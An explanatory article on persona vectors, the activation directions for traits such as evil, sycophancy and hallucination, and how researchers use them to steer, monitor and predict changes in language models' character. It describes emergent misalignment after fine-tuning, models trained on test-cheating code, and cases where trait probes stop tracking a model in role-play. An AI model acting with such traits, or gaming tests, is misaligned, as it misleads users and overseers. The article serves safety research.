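# Persona vectors: are character traits linear directions in language model activations?

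## How a character trait is turned into a direction

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or a habit of flattery. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey described these vectors in July 2025 in *Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models*. They claimed that an automated method can compute a trait's direction from only a plain-English description of the trait, and that pushing a model's internal state along this direction strengthens or weakens the trait. They then used these directions to predict how further training would change a model's character, and to prevent some of those changes.

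The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). According to Anthropic's announcement, *Persona vectors* (2025), the researchers also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two small models that anyone can download and inspect, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their claim draws on the linear representation hypothesis, the broader hypothesis that models represent high-level concepts as directions.

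### Activations, layers and directions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, these 4,096 numbers specify a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where distance and direction have their usual meanings.

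Each layer computes something from the running activation and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, they can add a vector of their own at some layer, and the later layers will process the result like any other activation.

A model's activations change with every prompt, but its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, change only in training. The first stage of training, pretraining on an enormous body of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant that answers questions. "Instruct" in a model's name means that it has been fine-tuned in this way.

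Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, had already subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another ("Love" minus "Hate", for example) and added the difference to a model's activations to change its output. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged such differences over many contrasting pairs of multiple-choice answers to reduce noise, and obtained vectors for behaviours including sycophancy and hallucination. The 2025 method keeps the subtraction and automates nearly all the other steps.

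### The recipe

Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation. Each pair has one prompt to elicit the trait and one to elicit its opposite. The model also writes neutral questions whose answers could show the trait. For evil, one question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

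The model under study then answers every question under every prompt. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) reran the procedure on both original models in *Steering at the Source*. They used five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which gave 200 responses, half of them produced under instructions to show the trait. They kept another 20 questions for testing.

A model told to be evil does not always give an evil answer, so a second model rates each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. In the 2025 paper, this second model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and its ratings were checked against human ones. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) built a vector for altruism this way, keeping a pair of responses only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. Without such a filter, refusals and half-hearted answers would weaken the contrast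 between the two sets of responses.

Sometimes no positive examples survive this stage. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to produce them when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so the subtraction could not be done. They obtained a working evil vector for the model only by extracting one from a fine-tuned variant and applying it to the original.

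For each response that passes, the researchers record the activation at every response token and average over the tokens. A whole answer thus becomes one point per layer. The averaging washes out whatever belongs to particular words and leaves what persists through the answer. Averaging again over all the responses on each side, and subtracting, gives the persona vector at that layer:

v = mean(trait) − mean(opposite)

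Since the same questions appear on both sides, their subject matter should largely cancel.

The calculation yields one vector per layer, and researchers usually choose among them by testing how well each one steers the model. The 2025 persona vectors paper searched at intervals of four layers and chose layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 16 for hallucination) and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which adapts the method to traits associated with mental-health crises, adds twice the vector at each candidate layer, discards layers where the judge rates the text below 50 for coherence, and keeps the remaining layer with the strongest trait. Because the vector is chosen partly for its success at steering, later steering results show the method at its best layer.

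Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. At the chosen layer, while the model generates its response, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative one pushes away from it.

Suppose that activations had two entries instead of thousands. If the responses that show the trait average to (4, 1) and their opposites to (1, −3), then the difference is v = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. An activation's projection, meaning how far it lies along v, is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the length of v. For the activation (2, 1), this is (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. Steering with α = 0.5 adds (1.5, 2) and moves the activation to (3.5, 3), whose projection is (3.5×3 + 3×4)/5 = 4.5. The increase of 2.5 is half the length of v. The two averages have projections of 3.2 and −1.8, so even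 this moderate steering moves the activation past the average for responses that show the trait.

### What steering did

In 2025, Anthropic found that adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information. Anthropic concluded that there was "a cause-and-effect relation" between the vectors and the character the models expressed.

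Showing that the direction v causes the trait requires a steering experiment. Because v is the difference between responses that show the trait and their opposites, the first group lies further along v on average by construction. Any other consistent difference between the groups would also end up in v. If evil answers happened to be shorter, v would partly encode brevity, and the projection onto v would still track evil well. Nor can a correlation rule out that v is a by-product that the rest of the network never uses. A steering experiment changes only the activation and keeps the question, the system prompt and the weights the same. If the answer turns malicious, something in the later layers responds to that change.

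*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested, on a different model, whether any large change to the activations makes a model misbehave. As controls, it steered with random directions of matched size and with vectors computed from the same responses after shuffling the labels "trait" and "opposite". Both controls left trait scores near zero or, for sycophancy, often lowered them. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

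Retests on the original models reproduce the main effect and show some limits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) extracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors with the unmodified pipeline and subtracted them in the two original models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Trait expression fell below 6% on every model, but it had started at only 4% to 34%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when strong steering against hallucination cut it to 40% in Llama.

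Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a trait makes text lose coherence sooner and more steeply than suppressing it does. This held for all six traits they tested on both models. The two-dimensional example suggests, but does not prove, that this happens because a large α moves activations into regions that ordinary text rarely reaches. Steering a model after training can also reduce its general capability.

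Steering can also change a model's decisions. Sun and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and chooses how much to give away. Without steering, the model gave $15 on average. With three times the altruism vector added, it gave up to $55. Subtracting the vector had a much smaller effect, and beyond a coefficient of −2 the gifts grew again. Subtracting a vector that reliably produces a trait therefore does not necessarily produce the opposite trait.

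Zeng and colleagues applied the formula to 53 traits in two newer models. They counted a trait as steerable if it scored below 70 on the judge's scale before steering and rose by at least 10 points with it. Twenty-eight traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others already scored 70 or above without steering, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. A vector may barely change these traits because their scores have little room to rise.

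### Vectors from the first weeks of training

All of this concerns finished assistants, so fine-tuning might be what creates trait directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked this by going back to pretraining. They used 17 of the snapshots that OLMo-3-7B's developers published from throughout its training.

The method had to change for base models, which have not learned to follow system prompts. The researchers replaced the system prompts with a description of a character named Alex, who means harm in one version and is kind in the other. They also rewrote each question as the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbour's lost wallet". The model continues the text, the judge filters the continuations, and the averaging and subtraction are the same as before. The researchers also expressed the steering coefficient as a fraction of the typical activation length, because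 that length varies a lot between snapshots.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. The recipe only works once the model can write coherent text, so the directions may well have existed earlier. Evil was strongly steerable almost at once, but humour was barely steerable even by the end of pretraining.

The early vectors also steered the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, although vectors from later snapshots did so more strongly. This is surprising because the direction changed so much in between. The cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically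 have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, but most of an early vector lies outside the direction of the final one. The transfer experiment does not show whether the steering comes entirely from the part they share or partly from the rest.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adjusts the strength of directions that form during pretraining. The evidence is good for OLMo-3. Results from a second model, Apertus-8B, mostly agreed, except that evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had little effect on the finished assistant.

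They also tried three ways of eliciting the evil character. One used descriptions of Alex, another had the model continue dialogues in which Alex speaks, and the third had it continue short stories. All three produced vectors that raised evil scores by about 10 to 13 points on average from a baseline under 2, but the cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5.

The vectors also differed in the text they produced. The researchers sorted the steered responses by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil, which are harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end dominated throughout. Wounded pride was more common with the vector from descriptions, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. The phrase "the evil direction" is therefore imprecise,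 because there are several such directions, and each reflects the texts it came from.

### Many vectors, one effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a model's behaviour is not enough to identify a unique steering vector. This is a mathematical reason to expect more than one direction to produce the same trait.

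A model ends its computation with logits, one score for each token that might come next. For a small push αv at some layer, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) records how sensitive each logit is to each entry of the activation. Suppose there is a vector w that the later layers ignore, so that Jw = 0. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v + w has the same effect as v. So does v plus any multiple of w, which makes infinitely many vectors with different directions and one effect. In the two-dimensional example, imagine that later layers respond only to the first entry. Then (3, 4) and (3, −4) steer identically, though the cosine between them is −0.28.

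The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for J to exist almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different personas, and that steering has some effect. It also relies on the linear approximation, whose error grows with the square of α, and on the researcher having access to a single layer with no further constraints on the vector. The most important assumption is that an ignored direction w exists. The shape of J does not guarantee one, because the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions. J also changes with the prompt, so the same w would have to be ignored on every prompt, which is a stricter condition than the proof states.

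The experiments are less conclusive than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. With ten directions per trait, the average difference in trait scores stayed below 0.2 standard deviations. But in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted the logits 85% to 105% as far as v did, depending on the trait. Such vectors clearly affect the later layers, but the classifiers that scored the traits did not detect the change.

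The estimate of how much of the space is inert has a similar weakness. It is based on the spread of activations over 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The paper also acknowledges that it has not shown that this unused space is the same space the later layers ignore. The tests do support the looser claim that many different vectors can have about the same effect on a trait score.

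The non-identifiability proof has limited consequences for persona vectors, because the 2025 recipe computes v from activations rather than inferring it from behaviour. With the prompts, the judge and the layer fixed, the recipe gives one answer apart from sampling noise. That noise is manageable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that for most datasets a vector computed from 100 pairs of examples has a cosine above 0.9 with one computed from 500. In the pretraining study, the cosines stayed at 0.93 or more when the judge model was replaced. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors remained effective when a much smaller model wrote the contrasting prompts. The proof also does not cast doubt on steering as a tool, as Venkatesh and Kurapath note.

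Adding v can make the model evil even if v is not how the model represents evil. A difference of means contains everything that separates the two sets of responses, including any part that later layers never use. Steering tests cannot detect that part, but it affects projections. In the example, the vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) steer identically, yet the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on the first and only 0.4 on the second. Projection onto a vector that steers well may therefore not measure the trait, so using persona vectors for measurement needs separate evidence.

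## Monitoring a model and predicting the effect of training data

The 2025 persona vectors paper tested projection as a measure of a trait just before a model responds, after fine-tuning, and in training data before the model is trained on it.

### Before the response begins

The researchers projected the model's activation at the last token of the prompt onto a trait's persona vector. They used system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and paired each with different questions. Anthropic reports that the projection was high when the response that followed was evil, sycophantic or full of invented facts, so the projection predicts the trait before the model starts to respond.

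This test is easy in one respect. The likely effect of a system prompt with instructions to be evil is obvious, and a projection that only separated such prompts from harmless ones would already correlate with behaviour. Prediction is more useful when a prompt's effect is hard to foresee. For instance, an instruction to "be supportive" can produce a chatbot that never disagrees.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a tool for people who write system prompts. It projects the activation of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of a user's system prompt onto vectors for 16 traits and displays the results as a chart. Participants' judgements differed from the projections on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, but the study does not show which were closer to the chatbot's behaviour. The chart increased users' trust but did not change how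 they revised their prompts.

### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

Monitoring a long conversation with a fixed vector assumes the direction means the same thing at the end as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found directions for which this is false in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to find a direction that separates true answers from false ones. With no earlier conversation, this direction also cleanly separated true and false answers to new questions. After a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives absurd answers, the false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the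 true ones.

That direction might have encoded only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore fitted a new one on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, and replayed two role-play conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it explains the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. General science questions kept roughly their original projections, but for questions about the conversation's own topic, the projections of the true and false answers swapped. The model's answers changed too, with accuracy on the chakra questions falling from 78% to zero. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the projections shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect.

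Lampinen and colleagues tested directions for factuality and ethics, fitted by a classifier at a single token, rather than persona vectors. They suggest that the projections flip because the model is playing a role. Such flips are a problem for lie detection, but a persona vector is supposed to track the role. Their steering results are more worrying for persona vectors. Steering along one direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, and if trait directions behave this way, a fixed vector will sometimes give the wrong reading. The study covered only a small number of conversations.

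*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, studied trait vectors themselves. It re-extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness while the model was prompted to play different personas. The vector for a given trait changed with the persona, as did its effect when used for steering and its usefulness as a probe, meaning a readout of some property from activations. The paper infers that probes taken from the default assistant may degrade as a model moves away from that character. This is a serious problem for monitoring, which is meant to catch a model that has stopped acting like the assistant.

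### Emergent misalignment and the shift after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways that the training data do not suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became harmful in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training domain. The content of the bad behaviour must also lie outside that domain, and the change must not be just a loss of ability. Researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and even harmless data.

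The 2025 persona vectors paper used datasets that provoke such changes, including bad medical advice, insecure code and misaligned opinions. One dataset contained wrong answers to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Models fine-tuned on these answers became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate, even though the answers themselves were neither malicious nor flattering.

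To see whether persona vectors register this kind of change, the researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning:

shift = (mean after − mean before) · v / |v|

This is the change in the average projection onto v, where |v| is the length of v. In the two-dimensional example, the shift would be 2.5 if fine-tuning moved a model's average activation exactly as steering with α = 0.5 did.

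Across the 2025 datasets, the shift along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned model showed. The vectors came from the original model when it was following a system prompt to show the trait. Fine-tuning changes the weights and involves no such instruction, so it could have made the model evil through an unrelated mechanism. The correlation is evidence that prompting and fine-tuning produce the trait through mechanisms that have something in common, although the shift could accompany the change in behaviour without causing it.

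Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, extended the mathematics experiment to a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. They had a model write wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the answers into five levels, using a judge model's ratings of how wrong each one was. An answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. As the mathematics answers got worse, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

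The researchers also projected each fine-tuned model's responses to 50 neutral questions onto eight persona vectors. In all four subjects, the projections shifted more when the training data was more wrong, and the shift was largest for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

### Projection difference

Measuring the shift requires a model that has already changed. Projection difference uses only the original model and the training data. For a prompt x, let a(x, y) be the average activation over the dataset's answer y, and a(x, y′) the average over the model's own answer y′. Then

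projection difference = [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / |v|

If the dataset's answer is at (5, 5), its projection onto v = (3, 4) is (15 + 20)/5 = 7. The model's own answer at (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so the projection difference is 5. Averaging this difference over all examples gives one number for the dataset, and the individual differences can be used to rank the examples.

The subtraction matters because a model can only learn from data what it does not already do. If the model's own answer were also at (5, 5), the difference would be zero, and training on this example should have little effect on the trait, however evil the example is.

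*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects projection difference to the influence function, an older tool that estimates how giving a training example more weight would change some behaviour of the trained model. The calculation uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the behaviour and the training error are to each of the model's weights, and a large matrix that describes how the error curves as the weights change. The paper defines the behaviour as the activation along v, then ignores both the curvature and the way a change in the weights carries over from one input to another. This leaves the product of v and the gradient of the error with respect to the activation. Treating that gradient as proportional to the gap between the dataset's answer and the model's own gives projection difference. The argument makes the method plausible, but any of these simplifications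 could fail on a particular dataset.

On 1,000 examples, projection difference took 142 seconds and influence functions took 1,161, not counting the compute-heavy preparation that influence functions need. Generating the model's own answers took most of the 142 seconds. Plain projection, which skips that step and uses only the dataset's answers, took 57 seconds.

In the 2025 experiments, projection difference predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. Kowal and colleagues tested whether it also identifies the individual examples responsible. They mixed harmful and harmless examples equally, ranked them by several methods, and fine-tuned the two original models again on parts of each mixture. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model considerably more evil than training on the whole mixture. For insecure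 code, the evil score was near 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

Projection-based methods did best when the training data resembled the questions used to test for the trait, as with medical advice and opinions. On the wrong mathematics answers, plain projection sometimes failed completely, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. The method is therefore weakest where a warning would be most useful, since a human reader would not expect wrong mathematics answers to make a model evil.

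### A test on real conversations

Researchers designed all of these datasets to change a model's character, but most of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models, has no such purpose. The 2025 researchers ranked its samples by projection difference and fine-tuned models on a high-ranked subset, a random subset and a low-ranked subset. The high-ranked subset produced more of the trait than the random one, and the low-ranked subset typically produced less.

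To test whether the pattern could be explained by openly evil or flattering answers in the high subset, which any reader could have removed, the researchers had a judge model discard samples that explicitly showed the trait. They then repeated the selection and training, and the pattern held. Some of the remaining samples also looked harmless to people. According to Anthropic, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to underspecified questions promoted hallucination. The second case makes sense because answering a vague question often means inventing the missing details.

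This is the best evidence that projection difference can find something a content filter misses, because the researchers trained models on the selected data and measured the result. But they compared the samples with the most extreme scores in a very large collection against a random sample. Such a comparison can show a difference even if the score predicts little about the many samples in between.

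Kowal and colleagues also tried filtering on a smaller real dataset, OASST1, whose human-written conversations are about 2–3% toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that plain projection ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The reduction in data is impressive, but the evil scores were all so low that the safety benefit is hard to judge.

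### What the data alone cannot reveal

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found limits to screening data with persona vectors. They projected their 20 datasets (four subjects at five levels of wrongness) through a model that had not been trained on them. Within each subject, the dishonesty projection tended to rise with wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But the subjects started from different baselines, so no single dishonesty threshold could separate safe datasets from dangerous ones. Across all 20 datasets, the correlation between projection and measured misalignment was only 0.05 for dishonesty, compared with 0.78 for machiavellianism. The test used plain projection, and subtracting the projection of the model's own answers might remove some of the difference between subjects.

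Their other test did subtract a baseline. For each fact, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, they made two datasets that assert the same falsehood. For one, they told a model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning on the questions and answers. The baseline for each false dataset was a counterpart that stated the truth.

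Both false datasets projected higher than their baselines on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Two ordinary content filters flagged at most about 2% of any false dataset, so the vectors detected something that the filters missed. But the projections did not predict how much each version would misalign the model. The two versions had similar projections on nearly every trait, yet the instructed version misaligned the model more on at least 11 of the 12 facts. The sycophancy projection differed consistently, but the researchers could not rule out that it reflected the compliant tone of the instructed answers.

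To explain the difference in damage, they used a separate probe for truth to estimate how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the original fact. Among models trained on the instructed version, the strength of this representation had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Misalignment seems to be worst in models that assert a falsehood while still representing the truth. If this is right, part of what determines the damage exists only after training, and it is unclear how a projection of the data through the original model could capture it.

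### Prediction from behaviour alone

It is also possible to predict a fine-tuned model's character without looking at activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers from one domain, such as unsafe medical advice. They measured how often each model gave unsafe answers in that domain and in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They then related the two rates by

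Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate inside the training domain, p_out is the rate outside it, and α and β are constants for a given pair of domains (this α is not the steering coefficient). The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would score −0.5 on repairs, which corresponds to a rate of 31%.

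For each of the 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted to the pooled results of the five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). Prediction is harder for a model left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was a clear exception on one pair. After it was trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope β for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

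This method needs an already fine-tuned model, because p_in measures that model's behaviour. It also needs earlier fine-tuning runs to establish the line. It can save a developer from testing every domain, but unlike projection difference, it cannot predict problems before training starts.

However, projection difference does not account for how the model is trained. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope from medical advice to repairs was 0.37 when they updated only the last three layers and 0.63 when they updated only the first three. With the same data and starting model, projection difference is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict that one model will spread its unsafe advice more widely than the other.

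Another approach gives a warning before training without using activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect a dataset and rate how coherently and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each kind of failure had appeared in other runs and how prone the target model already was to it. Given one case in which fine-tuning increased a failure and one in which it did not, this forecaster ranked the first as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading models that were given the data and asked directly for a forecast scored only 48% to 65%. The comparison did not include projection difference, so it does not show which method predicts better. But outsiders can use the forecaster on proprietary models, whose activations they cannot see.

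## Preventative steering, or adding the unwanted trait during training

A dataset that would damage a model's character may also teach it something useful, which the model would miss if the dataset were discarded. In 2025, researchers used persona vectors to train on such data without keeping the damage, either by subtracting the vector after fine-tuning or by adding it during fine-tuning.

In inference-time steering, the developer fine-tunes as usual, then subtracts the unwanted trait's vector whenever the model generates text. Anthropic reports that this reversed the change in character but made the models less capable. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector throughout fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. On the trait-inducing datasets, this left models with less of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning did, even though it pushed them towards the trait during training.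 It caused little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

According to Anthropic, fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's answers fit the training data. If the data are malicious, the weights have to shift the model towards malice. Adding the evil vector during training supplies this shift, so the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the shift disappears when the vector is removed. Anthropic loosely compares this to a vaccine.

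In the two-dimensional example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto v = (3, 4). Suppose the training answers fit best at a projection of 4. Plain fine-tuning would change the weights until the projection reached 4, and it would stay at 4 after training. Adding 0.4v during training already raises the projection to 4, so training doesn't have to change the weights to increase it. When the vector is removed after training, the projection returns to 2.

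### A test with new facts

Two members of the original team then tried preventative steering on a more ordinary task, teaching a model about recent events. To a model, a true statement about something that happened after its training data ends is much like an invented one, because the data supports neither. Training on such statements could therefore teach the model the facts, or teach it to make unsupported claims.

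The researchers had another model write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and turn each into 20 short conversations. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered about 6% of questions on these facts correctly, since some could be guessed from earlier events. Plain fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more.

Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original score of about 20 out of 100. Inference-time steering needed a coefficient of 2, and accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering needed a coefficient of 1.25, and accuracy was 79%. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering preserved them. Because the comparison holds hallucination constant, it is good evidence that preventative steering is the better method for this task. Preventative steering still lowered accuracy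 on the new facts by 14 percentage points.

They also applied preventative steering to two datasets that needed no correction, one of correct medical answers and one of the model's own answers. Evil stayed at zero and MMLU barely changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. These drops are hard to explain as relief from pressure, because the model's own answers do not push it towards any trait.

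### Reversing the pressure

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied how the vector affects training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers, which raised its evil score from 0 to 91.7. When they added the evil vector at layer 20 during training, with a coefficient of 2, the score reached only 33.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

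These controls test whether the model simply learned to be evil whenever its activations contained an unusual signal. If so, any vector would work, because the model would behave well once the signal was removed. The results rule this out as the whole explanation, although context plays some part. Under a system prompt that had not appeared in training, the steered model's evil score dropped from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points.

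The researchers then measured the gradient of the training error with respect to the activations at layer 20. The negative of this gradient is the direction of change in the activations that reduces the error fastest. Training pushes the model towards the trait if this direction has a positive cosine with the evil vector, and away from it if the cosine is negative. Before any fine-tuning, the average cosine on the malicious data was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the evil vector added. Both values are small because most of the gradient is unrelated to the evil vector, but the change of sign means that training with the vector added pushes the model away from the trait.

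Adding a random vector during training also pushes the model to offset that vector. This does not stop the model from becoming evil, because the data were not pushing it along that random direction.

Grant and colleagues tested whether the sign of the gradient's component along the evil vector matters by changing the gradient directly, without adding any vector. During one pass through the malicious data, they forced this component to attenuate the trait at every layer and token. The evil score reached 0.5, compared with 90.0 in an ordinary run of the same length. When they forced the component to amplify the trait, the score reached 96.1, and even on harmless data it reached 97.7, though coherence suffered badly. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect. Changing the gradient along the evil vector can therefore both cause and prevent the trait.

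But the reversal explains only part of how preventative steering works. When the researchers removed the component entirely from an undefended run, the model still reached 89.6. Under preventative steering, removing it raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so about 70% of the protection remained, and most of the effect is still unexplained.

### When the vector supplies too much

Anthropic's explanation can also be tested against the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. If the vector supplies the trait that fits the training data, adding it should lower the loss before training has changed any weights. Protection should also be best where the loss is lowest, because the weights need to change least there.

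Grant and colleagues found that the evil vector lowered the loss only at coefficients up to 1, and the loss was lowest at 0.75. At a coefficient of 2 the loss was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without steering, and a random vector of the same length raised it about as much. Yet larger coefficients protected the model better, with the evil score after training falling from 63.3 at a coefficient of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

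The loss and the gradient are closely related here. If L is the total loss and g is its gradient at a given token, then changing the steering coefficient α changes the loss at the rate

dL/dα = Σ g · v

where the sum runs over all tokens. At the minimum this rate is zero. Below the minimum, more of the vector would fit the data better, so training pushes the activations along v. Above it, the vector has overshot, and training pushes back.

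In the two-dimensional example, adding the whole of v raises the projection from 2 to 7, although the data fit best at 4. Training can correct this by changing the weights to lower the model's own projection by 3, to −1. When the developer removes the vector, the model is further from the trait than it was before training. A larger coefficient produces a larger correction.

Relief from pressure may therefore describe what happens at small coefficients, but the coefficients that protect well change the weights so that they suppress the trait. This fits the measurements taken after training without the vector added, when the model's average projection onto the evil vector was 7.0 lower than the original model's, whereas plain fine-tuning had raised it by 5.7. It also fits the results on harmless data, where sycophancy and hallucination fell below their normal levels.

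Preventative steering can also reduce a trait the model already has, whereas a vaccine does not usually cure a disease. Grant and colleagues took a model that already scored 91.7 for evil and trained it further on malicious answers. With a steering coefficient of 2, its score ended 61 points lower than without steering, and with a coefficient of 9 it ended 88 points lower. At coefficients of 100 or more, the trained models produced gibberish.

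### Asking for the trait in words

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait through the prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and left it out during testing. For example, if the training data contained programs that cheat on their tests, the prompt would ask for a program that cheats. In four settings, models learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill.

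Wichers and colleagues give an explanation similar to Anthropic's, that a model that already cheats on request does not have to learn cheating from the data. In support, they found that prompts that elicited a behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing it. They suggest that preventative steering can be seen as a variant of their method.

Grant and colleagues' measurements suggest that the two methods work differently. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as the shared explanation predicts. But they brought the gradient's cosine with the evil vector close to zero instead of reversing its sign, and removing the gradient's component along that vector during training did not weaken the prompts' protection. The researchers also tried to imitate the prompts by adding the average change they cause in the activations at all 28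 layers. This protected the model, but the resulting gradient was less similar to the gradient under the prompts than the gradient without any defense was.

The difference matters most when a model already has the trait. On the model that scored 91.7 for evil, inoculation prompts removed at most 1.6 points. On a milder model that scored 34.3, single prompts lowered the average to 25.5, and the vector lowered it to 2.1.

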